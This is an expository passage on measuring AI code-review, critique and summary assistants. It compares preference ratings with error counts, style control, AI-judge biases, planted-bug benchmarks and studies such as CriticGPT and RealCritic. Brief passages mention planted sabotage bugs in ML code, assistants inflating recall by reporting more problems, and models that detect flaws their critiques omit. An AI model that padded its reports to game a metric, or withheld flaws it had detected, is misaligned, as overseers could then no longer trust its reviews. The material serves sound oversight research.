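Before concluding that raters overlooked the bugs, the company should check which programs A won. B raised three times as many false alarms on the clean programs, and raters could fairly hold that against it. A won 58% of the 200 programs overall, so if it won all 80 clean ones, it won only 36 of the 120 buggy ones. In that case, raters preferred B by a wide margin on the buggy programs.

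### Rereading the programs that separate the assistants

The 46 programs where only one assistant found the bug are the ones to reread, because they are the only buggy programs where a rater could have preferred the review that missed the bug. On the other 74, the two reviews score the same against the key.

New raters first compare the two reviews of each program without being told about the bug. Then they read a description of the bug and choose again. Suppose that for 18 of the 46 programs they first pick the review that found the bug, and that this rises to 39 after they read the description. Most of the raters who first chose the other review evidently didn't know that it had missed something important.

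The 7 programs where raters still prefer the other review need a closer look. The bug may be trivial, the key may be wrong, or the review that found the bug may have surrounded it with so many false alarms that nobody would act on it. If the raters' preferences had hardly changed, say from 18 to 20, lack of information would be a poor explanation for them.

Describing the bug also shows raters what the researcher thinks is important, and some will switch just to comply. The company can test for this by describing a trivial flaw in a few other programs, such as a stray space that only one review mentions. If raters switch to that review too, part of the effect is due to raters complying.

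Second, the company should count raters' choices rather than rely on the reasons they give, because Wu's experiment with swapped answers showed that raters can fluently explain a choice they never made.

Descriptions may also make raters more consistent. McAleese and colleagues found that contractors agreed more often about which critique was better when the program came with a description of a known bug. But the programs with descriptions were different from those without, so the descriptions may not account for all of the improvement.

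### Counting the cost of each mistake

Even a rater who notices every bug could reasonably prefer A, because false alarms waste time. Whether B is better depends on how harmful a missed bug is compared with a false alarm.

On the 200 test programs, B misses 36 bugs and A misses 66. B therefore misses 30 fewer bugs but raises 16 more false alarms. B is better if a missed bug does more than about half as much harm as a false alarm, which is true for nearly any software.

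The company put bugs in 60% of the test programs. Suppose that only 5% of its everyday programs have one. Among 1,000 of these, 50 have a bug and 950 are clean. B finds 35 of the bugs and A finds 22.5 on average, so B misses 12.5 fewer. B also raises false alarms on 285 clean programs, 190 more than A's 95. At this bug rate, B is the better choice only if a miss does more than 190 ÷ 12.5 = 15.2 times as much harm as a false alarm.

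In general, if p is the share of programs with a bug, B is better when

cost of a miss / cost of a false alarm > ((1 − p) / p) × (difference in false alarm rates / difference in recall).

Here the last fraction is 0.20 / 0.25 = 0.8. If 20% of programs had a bug, the threshold would be 3.2.

If a false alarm takes a programmer ten minutes to dismiss, a ratio of 15.2 means that B is the better choice only if a missed bug does more harm than losing about two and a half hours of work. A bug that deletes active customers' accounts does far more harm than that, but a misaligned button may not. Of the programs B flagged on the test set, 78% really had the bug it named, but at a 5% bug rate only about one in nine would. For A, the figure would be about one in five. With so many false alarms, programmers may stop reading B's reviews altogether, and then its higher recall would not help them.

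So in everyday use the error counts may favour A, as the raters do. The threshold is approximate, because with 80 clean programs the true gap in false alarm rates could easily be 10 or 30 percentage points instead of 20, which would put the threshold at 7.6 or 22.8.

Mahmud's results show that the bug rate also affects which real model is the better reviewer. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash missed none of the 114 buggy designs but rejected 15 of the 114 correct ones. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 missed 4 and rejected 2. If 5% of designs had a bug, Gemini would be the better reviewer only if a miss were about 62 times as harmful as a false alarm. That figure rests on just four missed bugs, but it is far above the ratio of just over 3 that would be enough on Mahmud's own test set, where half the designs are buggy.

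### Correcting preferences for style

Raters may have preferred A because it writes longer or tidier reviews. Style control estimates how much of a preference goes with such features. It adds a term to the Bradley–Terry model:

logit P(A beats B) = a − b + g × (style difference)

The logit of a probability P is ln(P / (1 − P)), the logarithm of the odds. The strengths of the two assistants are a and b, and g measures how much raters reward the style feature. If there are several features, each has its own term. A program finds the strengths and values of g that best fit all the votes.

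Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang introduced this correction on the site's public ranking in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. They control for length and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. They divide the difference in length by the combined length, so 20 extra words count for more when the answers are short. The scaled difference is 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 words, and 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 words. In their data, length mattered far more than the other features. Arena's *Sentiment Control* extends the method to how positive an answer sounds.

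In the invented example, suppose A's reviews are always three times as long as B's. The length difference is then (3 − 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.5 for every pair. If g is also 0.5, length contributes 0.25 to the logit. The logit of 58% is 0.32, which leaves 0.07 for a − b, or a probability of about 52%. Most of the raters' preference for A would therefore be associated with length.

The company couldn't learn g from its own 200 votes, though. If A's reviews are always three times as long, the votes don't show how people would choose if the lengths were different. The company would need many votes on other pairs where the lengths vary. Huang and colleagues estimated their style terms from 795 votes in one round and 1,096 in the next. Their estimate for length rose from 0.17 to 0.39, and their estimate for bold text fell from 0.22 to about zero. The wide intervals around these estimates overlap, so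 the changes may be noise.

The correction can change which assistant appears best. In the first round of Huang and colleagues' vote, the longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes. NVIDIA's own version of the model led the best agent-trained version by 21 Elo points before the correction and by 1 point after it. On Compar:IA's live ranking in July 2026, GPT-5.3 moved from 47th place to 1st when Zilinskas and colleagues switched the correction on.

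Correcting a ranking for length and formatting can remove real quality, because longer answers may win by being more complete and stronger models may organize their answers better. The corrected ranking is therefore not necessarily a ranking by substance. Zilinskas and colleagues tested this by comparing rankings of 38 models with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The correlation with the index was 0.72 for the uncorrected ranking, 0.70 for the ranking corrected for formatting, and 0.64 for the one corrected for formatting, length and language. The formatting correction brought the ranking no closer to any of the seven benchmarks they tried, although the differences were small enough to be due to chance. They recommend publishing both the corrected and uncorrected rankings.

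A better test would hold the content fixed and vary the style. The company could have an editor rewrite B's reviews in A's style without changing which bugs they report, and then collect new votes. If B then wins, raters were responding to the writing in the original vote.

### How the measurement goes wrong

Some planted errors are easy to find because they look planted. *BuggyMLE* (2026), which plants bugs in machine-learning code, rates each bug's realism from 1 to 5. Bugs rated 1 are obvious sabotage with made-up comments justifying it, so an assistant could find them by noticing an odd comment. Those rated 4 or 5 look like honest mistakes, such as returning the order of sorted items where the program needs each item's rank.

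Researchers can check whether planted errors look natural by mixing them with natural ones and asking experts to tell them apart. *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026) did this with 12 of each. The experts who judged bugs for *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) couldn't reliably tell which ones a language model had planted. But planted errors that look natural can still be easier to find than natural ones. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) gets closer to real mistakes by training models to reverse programmers' fixes to real bugs.

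Assistants can also increase recall by reporting more problems. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims were more likely to include the known bug, but also more likely to include nitpicks and false alarms. Among the agents that Paina and colleagues tested, the correlation between recall and the number of bugs reported was 0.94. Precision barely changed as the lists grew, but someone still has to read the extra reports. Raising the reasoning effort of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna from lowest to highest increased recall from 5.3% to 17.3% and the number of reports from 2,027 to 6,636.

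*OpenCodeReview* (2026) shows that recall and precision can differ widely. Some versions of Anthropic's Claude Code had a recall of 23% to 29% and a precision of 7% to 8%, while OpenAI's Codex had a recall of 5% and a precision of 28%. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* also reports how often an assistant's first finding is the known bug, a useful measure for developers who read only the top of the list. *CR-Bench* (2026) adds the number of bugs found to the number of other valid suggestions, then divides the total by the number of useless or false comments. This counts real problems that are missing from the answer key, but it gives a serious bug and a minor suggestion equal value.

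AI judges are a risky substitute for either group of people, because they may share the raters' biases. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists several known biases of AI judges, including a preference for longer answers, for fluent style over factual accuracy, and for text the judge wrote itself. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji tested crowdworkers, experts and AI judges on deliberately flawed answers and found that the ratings were biased towards answers with factual errors.

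In *RSI Arena*, scores from WildBench, a chat benchmark with an AI judge, had a correlation of 0.95 with human ratings of the models. A judge that predicts votes this well can save money on votes, but it would be a poor way to count errors, since it probably repeats the voters' mistakes. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2025) reports no correlation between AI judges' preferences and progress on more concrete measures.

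The wording of the task affects AI judges too. Li, Zhao and colleagues had twelve graduate students and six AI models score the same 150 items on three scales. The two groups agreed most on the 0 to 5 scale and least on the 0 to 10 scale. The AI models also agreed with each other much less about open-ended quality than about tasks with clearer answers. This is consistent with AI judges doing well at matching reports to a known bug, which is a much narrower question than which review is better.

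When Mahmud showed models a buggy and a correct design side by side, Llama 3.3 70B changed its answer on 20 of 114 pairs after the two designs swapped places, so researchers should run every pair in both orders. Three of the weaker models became about 8 percentage points more accurate when they had to give their reasons before their verdict. Asking a model the same question five times and taking the majority answer didn't help, because all five answers matched on more than 90% of items.

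The hardest mistake to notice is having the same kind of rater make the key and give the preferences. The key then omits the errors that the raters miss, so the two methods appear to agree. If Hosking and colleagues had used their crowdworkers' marks as the key in the experiment on tone, assertive answers would have looked both more convincing and more accurate.

A key written by an AI model can cause the same problem when the assistants under test resemble that model. Paina and colleagues compared repeated runs of GPT-5.6 Luna and found that, within the same type of bug, the runs overlapped with one another a median of 6.3 times as much as with the maintainers' fixes. A key taken from one of those runs would make the others look thorough. At least part of the key should therefore come from a source that neither the raters nor the assistants influenced, such as running the program.

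## Comparing assistants that write critiques

The person who rates a critique can also record which errors it found, so a researcher can collect both kinds of score on one form. McAleese and colleagues did this in 2024 with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to find problems in ChatGPT's answers. Saunders and colleagues had earlier trained models to critique summaries, whereas CriticGPT mostly reviewed short Python programs. Each of its critiques quotes passages from the program and comments after each one.

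In one example, a user wants a function that opens files only if they are inside a directory called "safedir". ChatGPT's function checks whether the file's path begins with that name, so it also opens files in a directory called "safedir2". CriticGPT caught this security hole. It also objected that the function can only read files and not write to them, and that it prints error messages. The researchers concede that it overstated how serious these other issues were. A programmer who reads the critique has to sort the security hole from the minor objections.

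### Planting the bugs

To build an answer key, contractors edited ChatGPT's programs to add subtle bugs and described each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. They also ran an AI critic on the edited program three times and checked that it missed the bug at least once. OpenAI didn't enforce this rule strictly, but the bugs still became noticeably harder for the researchers and AI critics to find. Contractors tested much of the training data against ChatGPT and much of it against an early CriticGPT.

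Contractors kept the bugs that an AI critic tended to miss, which makes AI critics look worse than they would on a random set of bugs. The bugs weren't selected for being missed by human reviewers. So when AI critics find more of these bugs than people do, this selection rule can't be the reason.

A critic could also score well without finding the bugs if edited programs looked different from untouched ones. McAleese and colleagues tested for this by training other models to tell the two apart. Small models did poorly, so the edits were not trivially easy to detect.

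Planting bugs takes more work than collecting critiques of ordinary programs, but it gives raters something definite to check. Without a known bug, a rater may be unable to verify an obscure complaint or notice a serious problem that every critique missed. Many ordinary programs have no serious bug. Critics that the researchers trained only on programs without planted bugs did much worse on both planted and natural bugs, though GPT-4 did the grading in that comparison. The researchers suspect that the reward model learned less from critiques of these programs because raters disagreed about them so often.

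### How the ratings became a reward

Raters saw four critiques of the same program at once, without knowing who or what had written them. For each critique, they answered questions about the known bug, severe omissions, false or trivial complaints, conciseness and overall quality. The researchers call a critique comprehensive if it covers every severe problem.

Raters agreed most about whether a critique had caught the known bug. They agreed less about nitpicks and comprehensiveness, and they often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall.

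Two features of the study brought the overall ratings closer to the error counts. Raters were instructed to favour accurate, comprehensive and concise critiques that avoided nitpicks. They could also see the description of the known bug, as the software company's raters could when they chose for the second time. Even where these informed ratings match the error counts, an ordinary customer's ratings might not.

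The training was standard RLHF. The contractor who had planted a bug ranked three AI critiques of the program along with a "gold" critique made from the contractor's description of the bug. Contractors tended to overrate their own work, though they occasionally rated an AI critique above it. The reward model was trained only on the overall rankings, so catching the planted bug raised a critic's reward only to the extent that it led raters to rank the critique higher.

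### Where the two signals agreed and where they split

For comparison, OpenAI paid contractors to write critiques. They had a median of five years of Python experience, could run the code and look things up, and typically spent about fifty minutes on each program. None of them rated their own critiques in this evaluation.

The preference ratings and the error counts agreed on planted bugs. Raters preferred AI critiques to those by human contractors more than 80% of the time, and both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught far more of the bugs than the contractors did. McAleese and colleagues think the main reason is that the contractors made fewer comments. The contractors also lacked knowledge of some Python libraries, and some of the bugs were hard. The researchers expect that better human reviewers exist, but these contractors were the kind of people who supplied ChatGPT's training data.

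The natural bugs came from programs that ChatGPT had written and that an earlier contractor had rated low, pointing out a clear problem. People had therefore already caught every one of them. Here the preference for AI critiques was smaller:

| Comparison on natural bugs | How often raters preferred the first |
|---|---|
| CriticGPT over unaided contractors | 62.8% |
| Contractors helped by CriticGPT over unaided contractors | 60.4% |
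| CriticGPT over ChatGPT | 62.7% |

Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones, even though the AI critiques contained many more nitpicks and fake problems. This preference may be reasonable, because CriticGPT's critiques were also more comprehensive, and a rater who cares more about missed bugs than wasted time would choose them. But someone who saw only the 62.8% preference rate could easily assume that CriticGPT was the more accurate reviewer, even though people made fewer false complaints.

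The contractors who had help from CriticGPT started from a form that already contained its critique. They often deleted its comments or left them as they were, and less often added their own. The resulting critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's and had fewer false and trivial complaints. Even so, raters preferred the two kinds of critique over those of unaided contractors at rates too close to separate, 60.4% and 62.8%. Perhaps raters didn't much mind the false complaints, or the study was too small to show how much they minded.

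### A critic that improved on planted bugs only

OpenAI also tested CriticGPT with reinforcement learning alone, without the search step that normally follows. On planted bugs, raters strongly preferred this version to ChatGPT, and it missed fewer bugs. By a rough extrapolation, matching its recall by enlarging the underlying model alone would have taken about 30 times as much computing power in the initial training. But on natural bugs, its critiques could be less comprehensive than plain ChatGPT's.

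McAleese and colleagues suggest two reasons for CriticGPT's shortfall against ChatGPT. CriticGPT had become more cautious, so it made fewer false complaints but also missed more bugs. ChatGPT also had far more training than CriticGPT. To test the effect of this difference, they trained another version of ChatGPT with a training budget similar to CriticGPT's. CriticGPT beat that version on natural bugs in both precision and recall, so the difference in training explains at least part of the shortfall.

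CriticGPT also learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. This is a risk for anyone who trains a critic on planted errors. If contractors rarely plant, say, a missing check for an empty file, then pointing one out seldom raises a critique's rating, and the critic may stop mentioning it. Measuring recall on more planted bugs won't reveal the problem, because those bugs leave out the same types of error.

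The 62.7% preference over ChatGPT on natural bugs is for the version with the search step, which was more comprehensive than ChatGPT. For the less comprehensive version, the researchers report a preference result on planted bugs, where it also had the better recall. Neither result shows that people preferred the critic that found fewer errors. The measures that disagreed were recall on planted bugs and comprehensiveness on natural ones.

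### Searching for longer critiques

The search step, Force Sampling Beam Search, makes a cautious critic say more. It works by generating many critiques and choosing among them:

1. The program makes the critic begin by quoting a passage from the answer under review, and samples four versions of the critique that follows.
2. The reward model scores the four, and the program keeps the best two.
3. The program removes any closing remarks from those two, makes the critic quote another passage, and samples four continuations of each.
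4. It again keeps the best two and repeats, until there have been four rounds in all. The first round produces 4 candidates and the other three produce 8 each, for a total of 28.
5. From all 28, it picks the critique with the highest total of reward score + bonus × number of quoted passages.

The size of the bonus determines how long the final critique is. Suppose one candidate quotes two passages and has a reward score of 1.5, while another quotes five and has a score of 0.9. With a bonus of 0.1 per passage, the short critique wins 1.7 to 1.4. With a bonus of 0.3, the long one wins 2.4 to 2.1. Padding a critique with poor complaints doesn't help, because it lowers the reward score by more than the bonus adds.

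McAleese and colleagues tried four sizes of bonus, which produced CriticGPT critiques with an average of two, three, four or five quoted passages. The standard version uses the setting that averages four. More comprehensive critiques also contained more false and trivial complaints. A developer can adjust this trade-off by changing the size of the bonus, without retraining. The same search and reward model also made plain ChatGPT's critiques more comprehensive, but no setting gave them high precision.

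For a given level of comprehensiveness, contractors working with CriticGPT wrote critiques with fewer spurious complaints than any setting of the search could achieve. This makes sense if checking a complaint is easier than thinking of it. A contractor who would never have noticed the "safedir2" problem can probably confirm it in a minute once someone points it out, and can delete a complaint that turns out to be wrong.

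Nobody knows which point on the curve is best for training. To find out, OpenAI would have had to collect a separate training set with each setting, train an assistant on each set and compare them, which the researchers considered too expensive. The formula for weighing the harm of a miss against the harm of a false alarm would help a company choose a setting for code review, but the company would have to put a number on each harm.

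### Rechecking answers rated "flawless"

McAleese and colleagues also used CriticGPT to look for errors that raters had missed. The version without search critiqued a large set of ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated flawless. If a critique raised a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique at hand. In 24% of these reviews, the person agreed that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the answer's rating substantially. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of answers that a first contractor had rated flawless.

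CriticGPT found hundreds of errors in responses that had been rated flawless. Most were in tasks unrelated to code, although CriticGPT was trained as a critic on code. This is good evidence that a response rated flawless can contain a serious error.

The gap between 24% and 6% is weaker evidence that critiques help people notice errors, because the two figures describe different sets of answers. The 24% covers only answers where CriticGPT had raised a problem, which are probably worse than average. If it raised a problem in a quarter of all answers rated flawless, reviewers would have confirmed errors in 24% of that quarter, or 6% of the whole set, the same rate that second contractors reached without critiques. If it raised a problem in half of them, reviewers would have confirmed errors in 12% of the whole set, twice that rate.

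Reviewers may also have accepted some critiques that were wrong. A fairer experiment would use only the answers where CriticGPT raised a problem, show the critiques to only half of the reviewers, and have experts decide which problems were real. It could include a few critiques with invented problems to measure how often reviewers accept them.

The 24% also means that the reviewer did not confirm a serious problem in about three cases out of four. The reviews may still be worthwhile for a company looking for bad training data, since each has roughly a one in four chance of finding some. The researchers improved the odds further by starting with the critiques that their reward model scored highest.

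### Asking what a critique achieves

McAleese and colleagues tried to measure directly whether reading a critique helps people, which counting the errors in it can't establish. They used competition programming problems, where a set of tests determines which solutions are correct. Contractors saw one solution that passed the tests and one that failed, along with an AI critique of each, and had 20 minutes to identify the correct one without running the code. The critiques didn't make them significantly more accurate.

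The researchers think the likely cause is that the critic's task was unfairly hard. They had sampled ChatGPT many times to find pairs that would challenge people, while the critic got a single attempt at each solution and usually couldn't find the bug. They also used an early critic without the search step. The result shows that a critic with good recall on one set of bugs may not help raters with harder ones, though it doesn't show that critiques are useless.

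In *RealCritic*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) score a critique by whether the correction that follows from it is right. They designed this partly in response to CriticBench, an older test in which a model critiques a solution and judges whether the solution is correct. CriticBench counts the critique as good if that judgment is right, but a model can guess correctly or reach the right judgment for a bad reason.

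When Tang and colleagues had people judge the quality of critiques from CriticBench, the verdicts turned out to be a poor guide:

| | Verdict right | Verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **People judged the critique good** | 55.3% | 14.6% |
| **People judged the critique poor** | 26.0% | 4.1% |

Critiques that people rated good had the right verdict 79% of the time (55.3 out of 69.9), and those they rated poor had it 86% of the time (26.0 out of 30.1), so a right verdict was not a sign of a good critique. People may have misjudged some of these critiques, especially the 14.6% that they liked despite a wrong verdict. McAleese and colleagues have independent evidence that recognizing a bad program and explaining what is wrong with it are different skills. In the tenth of cases where their best model for spotting edited programs was most confidently wrong, their critics still caught the bug about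 54% of the time.

RealCritic uses 2,093 solutions to mathematics, science and general reasoning problems that have a definite answer. About half of the solutions are correct. The model writes a critique and then a corrected solution, and it scores a point if the corrected solution has the right answer. A model that approves every solution would therefore score about 50%. To score higher, a model has to fix more solutions than it spoils.

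The six models that Tang and colleagues tested date from 2024, and current ones are far stronger. Their average scores ranged from 55.1% to 65.6%, with OpenAI's o1-mini the highest. All six scored above 84% on grade-school mathematics. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, they all scored below 50%, which is worse than if they had left every solution unchanged. Much of the loss came from false alarms, where the models judged correct answers to be wrong and changed them.

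Five of the six models lost between 1.8 and 5.1 percentage points on average when they critiqued and revised their own solutions. Only o1-mini improved, by 3.3 points. Some of that gain may not be due to better reasoning, since its first attempts were oddly poor on certain sets. On college mathematics, it initially scored 20.1%, while every other model initially scored above 40%.

A test like this has an advantage over preference ratings, because a polite or well-organized critique doesn't score higher unless the answer improves. It also combines missed errors and false alarms in one number. But that number depends on how many of the solutions are wrong to begin with. Suppose a critic fixes 30% of wrong solutions and spoils 10% of right ones. If 50 out of 100 solutions are right at first, it fixes 15 and spoils 5, which leaves 60 right. If 90 are right at first, it fixes 3 and spoils 9, which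 leaves 84 right, fewer than before the critiques.

Another difficulty is that the same model writes both the critique and the correction. A model that is good at mathematics could ignore the solution it is meant to review and solve the problem again. Tang and colleagues adjusted their instructions and checked the outputs to discourage this. Four of the six models scored lower when they critiqued someone else's solution than when they solved the same problems from scratch, so reading a solution seems to have misled them at least some of the time. It would be clearer how much each critique contributes if one separate model wrote the corrections for every critic.

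### Damaging critiques on purpose

Critiques can also affect models that train on them. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (Cen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this with detailed descriptions of short videos. An AI model drafts a description, and a trained annotator writes a critique that lists what is wrong or missing and how to fix it. The model then rewrites the description from the critique, and the annotator keeps revising the critique until the rewritten description is right. A reviewer then checks the work, and both annotator and reviewer earn bonuses for accuracy. In effect, every critique has to pass a test like RealCritic's before it enters the data.

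Cen and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-VL, on about 15,000 of these drafts, critiques and corrected descriptions. To learn which qualities of a critique matter, they had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro damage the critiques in one way at a time and repeated the training. They then measured how closely the trained model's wording matched the reference descriptions, and how often it distinguished a corrected description from the faulty draft, where guessing would give 50%.

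| Critiques used in training | Match with reference descriptions | Picks the corrected description |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 18.2 | 89.8% |
| Fixes removed | 13.4 | 67.2% |
| A needed correction left out | 12.5 | 56.6% |
| A false claim put in | 12.1 | 47.1% |
| Written by annotators, before the reviewer's check | 14.8 | 73.1% |
| Written by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.7 | 62.0% |

All three kinds of damage removed most of the benefit. A model trained on the descriptions without critiques scored 12.0 for its own descriptions, so critiques with false claims gave almost no benefit.

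False claims did the most harm, but the experiment doesn't establish that false alarms are worse than missed errors. To make a critique inaccurate, Gemini might change "the man is wearing black, not white" to "the man is wearing blue, not white", which adds a false statement and removes a true one. Gemini also added false complaints to critiques of error-free drafts, but the omission test left those critiques unchanged, so the inaccurate version had more damaged examples. A fair comparison would damage the same number of critiques in each version and keep the true corrections when adding false ones.

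The result for missing fixes is more relevant to why raters and error counts disagree. A critique that says "the man is not wearing white" has the same recall and precision as one that adds that he is wearing black, because both find the same error. But the one with the fix was much more useful for training, and a person revising the description would surely prefer it too. If raters favour an assistant whose critiques explain how to fix errors over one that finds slightly more of them, they may be right, but the error count wouldn't show why unless it also recorded fixes.

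### When experts' preferences are the answer key

No set of tests can settle whether a research proposal is good. A proposal may rest on a misunderstanding of earlier work or be impossible to carry out, but often the most a researcher can do is ask experts which of two proposals they prefer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) measures how well AI models predict these preferences. The experts' preferences serve as the answer key, so a model makes an error whenever it disagrees with the expert.

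Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for research on AI safety, and ten researchers in the field scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers read each proposal, scored it alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

At first, when one researcher preferred one proposal to another, researchers from the other pair agreed only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement was 68% for preferences that a researcher still held with strong confidence after the discussion, and no higher than 59% for any other combination of confidence and stage. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals where the researcher's scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs with an estimated agreement of 77%.

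The recorded discussions show why experts disagreed. In 17% of cases one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. Showing the expert the passage or the paper could fix these problems, just as a description of the bug helps someone rating code reviews. But more careful reading wouldn't resolve the disagreements in the 23% of cases where experts had different expectations about matters such as how well a technique would work elsewhere, or in the 21% where they placed different weight on importance, novelty and practicality.

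The best of the 19 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' choices 60% of the time. With 92 pairs, the 95% interval runs from about 50% to 70%, so the score is only just distinguishable from chance. If 19 models had guessed independently, the best would have reached 60% close to half the time. There is some reason to think the result was more than luck, since Fable 5 scored 48% when it reasoned briefly and 60% when it reasoned at length, and longer reasoning improved its score by the same amount when it had to score proposals one at a time.

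The other 18 models all scored within the range that guessing could produce, and no model came close to the experts' estimated 77%.

Some of the models' mistakes had little to do with research. Swapping the order of two proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

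Other disagreements are harder to interpret. If a model picks the proposal that the experts rejected, it may have poor judgement, or it may have noticed something they missed. The benchmark can't distinguish these cases, because nobody carried out the proposals and compared their results. The 77% only estimates how often other experts would make the same choice, so it isn't a ceiling on good judgement.

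*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) scored research judgement by experimental results instead. Models and 24 human experts designed experiments for eight open-ended problems in AI research, and the same coding agent ran the experiments for every model. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best expert's score on each task with less than half the computing power, an estimated 2.3 times the expert's efficiency (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). This result doesn't contradict the August test, which used older models and measured a different skill, choosing between proposals. But a model that often disagrees with experts about which research looks promising could still be better than they are at getting results.

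## Comparing assistants that summarize

Raters can judge a summary's style by reading the summary alone, but to judge its accuracy they also have to read the source, which is often much longer. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues (2026) asked emergency physicians to check one-sentence summaries of patients' histories against hospital notes that averaged about 5,600 words per patient. Raters can't test a summary by running it, as a programmer can with a program, and a sentence that the assistant made up reads as smoothly as one it took from the notes.

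### Unsupported, distorted and missing content

Suppose a town council publishes this notice: "The Mill Road library will close on 3 March while builders repair the roof. The work should take six weeks. Until the library reopens, a van outside the town hall will lend books, but borrowers can't return any." An assistant summarizes it in three sentences: "The Mill Road library will close on 3 March for roof repairs. The work will take six months. Residents have asked the council to reconsider."

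The first sentence is accurate. The second distorts the notice, which gives six weeks. The third is unsupported, because the notice mentions no such request. The summary also omits the van and the problem with returns. Raters can easily overlook an omission, because nothing in the summary prompts them to look for it.

In *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026), most failures were subtle distortions or over-interpretations of the record rather than pure inventions. The longer summaries tended to be more complete but were no more faithful.

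Unsupported content isn't always a fault. If the assistant had correctly added that Mill Road is in Cambridge, some readers would be glad to know. Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, therefore had annotators label additions "benign" when common knowledge or sound reasoning supported them. Whether such additions count against a model affects which model looks best. Among ten models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the fourth-lowest rate of summaries with clearly unwanted content, at 49%. Counting benign and disputed additions as well raised its rate to 84% and moved it to a tie for seventh. Both rates are high because the researchers deliberately chose difficult summaries.

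### Helping people find flaws

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI ran an early test of whether an AI critic could help people check summaries (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022). They trained models on topic-based summaries, which cover one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting. In one story, the narrator describes a king who does all the work himself, and the last line reveals that he is "Minecraft Steve". A summary placed the story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the setting is a video game.

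The researchers then asked reviewers to list every flaw they could find in summaries of longer passages, with no time limit. The model wrote some of the summaries, and people wrote others as well as they could. The same people also wrote deliberately misleading versions, each with a flaw meant to be hard to notice. Half of the reviewers worked alone, and the other half saw eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore.

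| | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Model's summaries in which reviewers found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of the model's summaries, out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Deliberate flaws that reviewers found | 27% | 45% |
| Valid criticisms per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

Across all three kinds of summary, reviewers with help found about 50% more flaws. They also gave lower ratings, so unaided reviewers probably gave some of their higher ratings because they had missed flaws.

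Reviewers might have accepted false criticisms just because the model suggested them. To check, Saunders and colleagues asked the writers of the misleading summaries to judge the criticisms. The writers considered 71% valid when reviewers had the model's help and 73% when they didn't, so the extra criticisms were about as sound as the rest. Most of the extra ones were minor, however, and the largest group concerned missing content. Even with help and unlimited time, reviewers missed more than half of the deliberate flaws.

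Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticize. People found flaws in more than 85% of the smallest model's summaries but in fewer than 70% of the best model's, partly because the better model's summaries had fewer flaws. But even among summaries in which people had found a flaw, a critic of a given size wrote fewer helpful critiques when a larger model had written the summary. Larger models were also better critics, and their ability to criticize their own summaries improved faster than the summaries became harder to criticize.

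In *STORYSUMM* (2024), a set of story summaries, newer models similarly make more of the errors that are hard to detect. The set contains only 35 unfaithful summaries, so the trend is tentative. If it holds, developers can't assume that when reviewers report fewer errors in a new model, the model makes correspondingly fewer errors.

### The gap between detecting and explaining a flaw

A model may be able to tell that a summary is poor without being able to say why. Saunders and colleagues trained the same model to do two things: estimate the probability that an answer has a flaw, and write a critique that names one. They compared these abilities by using each to choose between answers:

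1. The model writes two answers to the same question.
2. In the detection test, the researchers keep the answer that the model considers less likely to have a flaw.
3. In the critique test, the model writes a critique of each answer. A person judges whether each critique is valid and how serious the flaw is, and the researchers keep the answer with the less serious flaw.
4. People rate the answers that each test kept.

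If detection selects better answers than critiques do, the model has information about quality that its critiques leave out. Saunders and colleagues found such a gap for topic-based summaries, and it didn't shrink as the models grew. They also found one for a type of logic puzzle, but for addition and reading comprehension questions, critiques selected better answers than detection did.

The researchers suggest that the model might recognize the writing style of a person whose summaries are often poor and lower its estimate without identifying any error. The gap therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model found specific errors and left them out.

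Because of this gap, counting the errors in an assistant's critiques can underrate how well it detects poor summaries. A researcher can also ask the assistant for the probability that a summary is poor. This could help decide which summaries a person should check first, but it doesn't show what to look up in the source.

### When people pass a summary that is mostly right

Many answer keys for summaries have one label per summary, a person's judgment of whether the whole text is faithful. By the usual definition, a single unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) tested whether people apply this definition and concluded that people often call a summary faithful when most, but not all, of it is.

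The researchers had five open AI models judge every summary sentence as faithful (1) or unfaithful (0). If a summary's three sentences score 1, 1 and 0, the strict rule takes the lowest score, 0, while a more lenient reader might use the average, 0.67. People's labels matched the average better than the lowest score for all five judges on two of four datasets, and for three of the five on the other two. The differences were modest. For Qwen3-32B, the most accurate judge, the correlation with people's labels on the largest dataset was 0.47 for the average and 0.39 for the lowest score.

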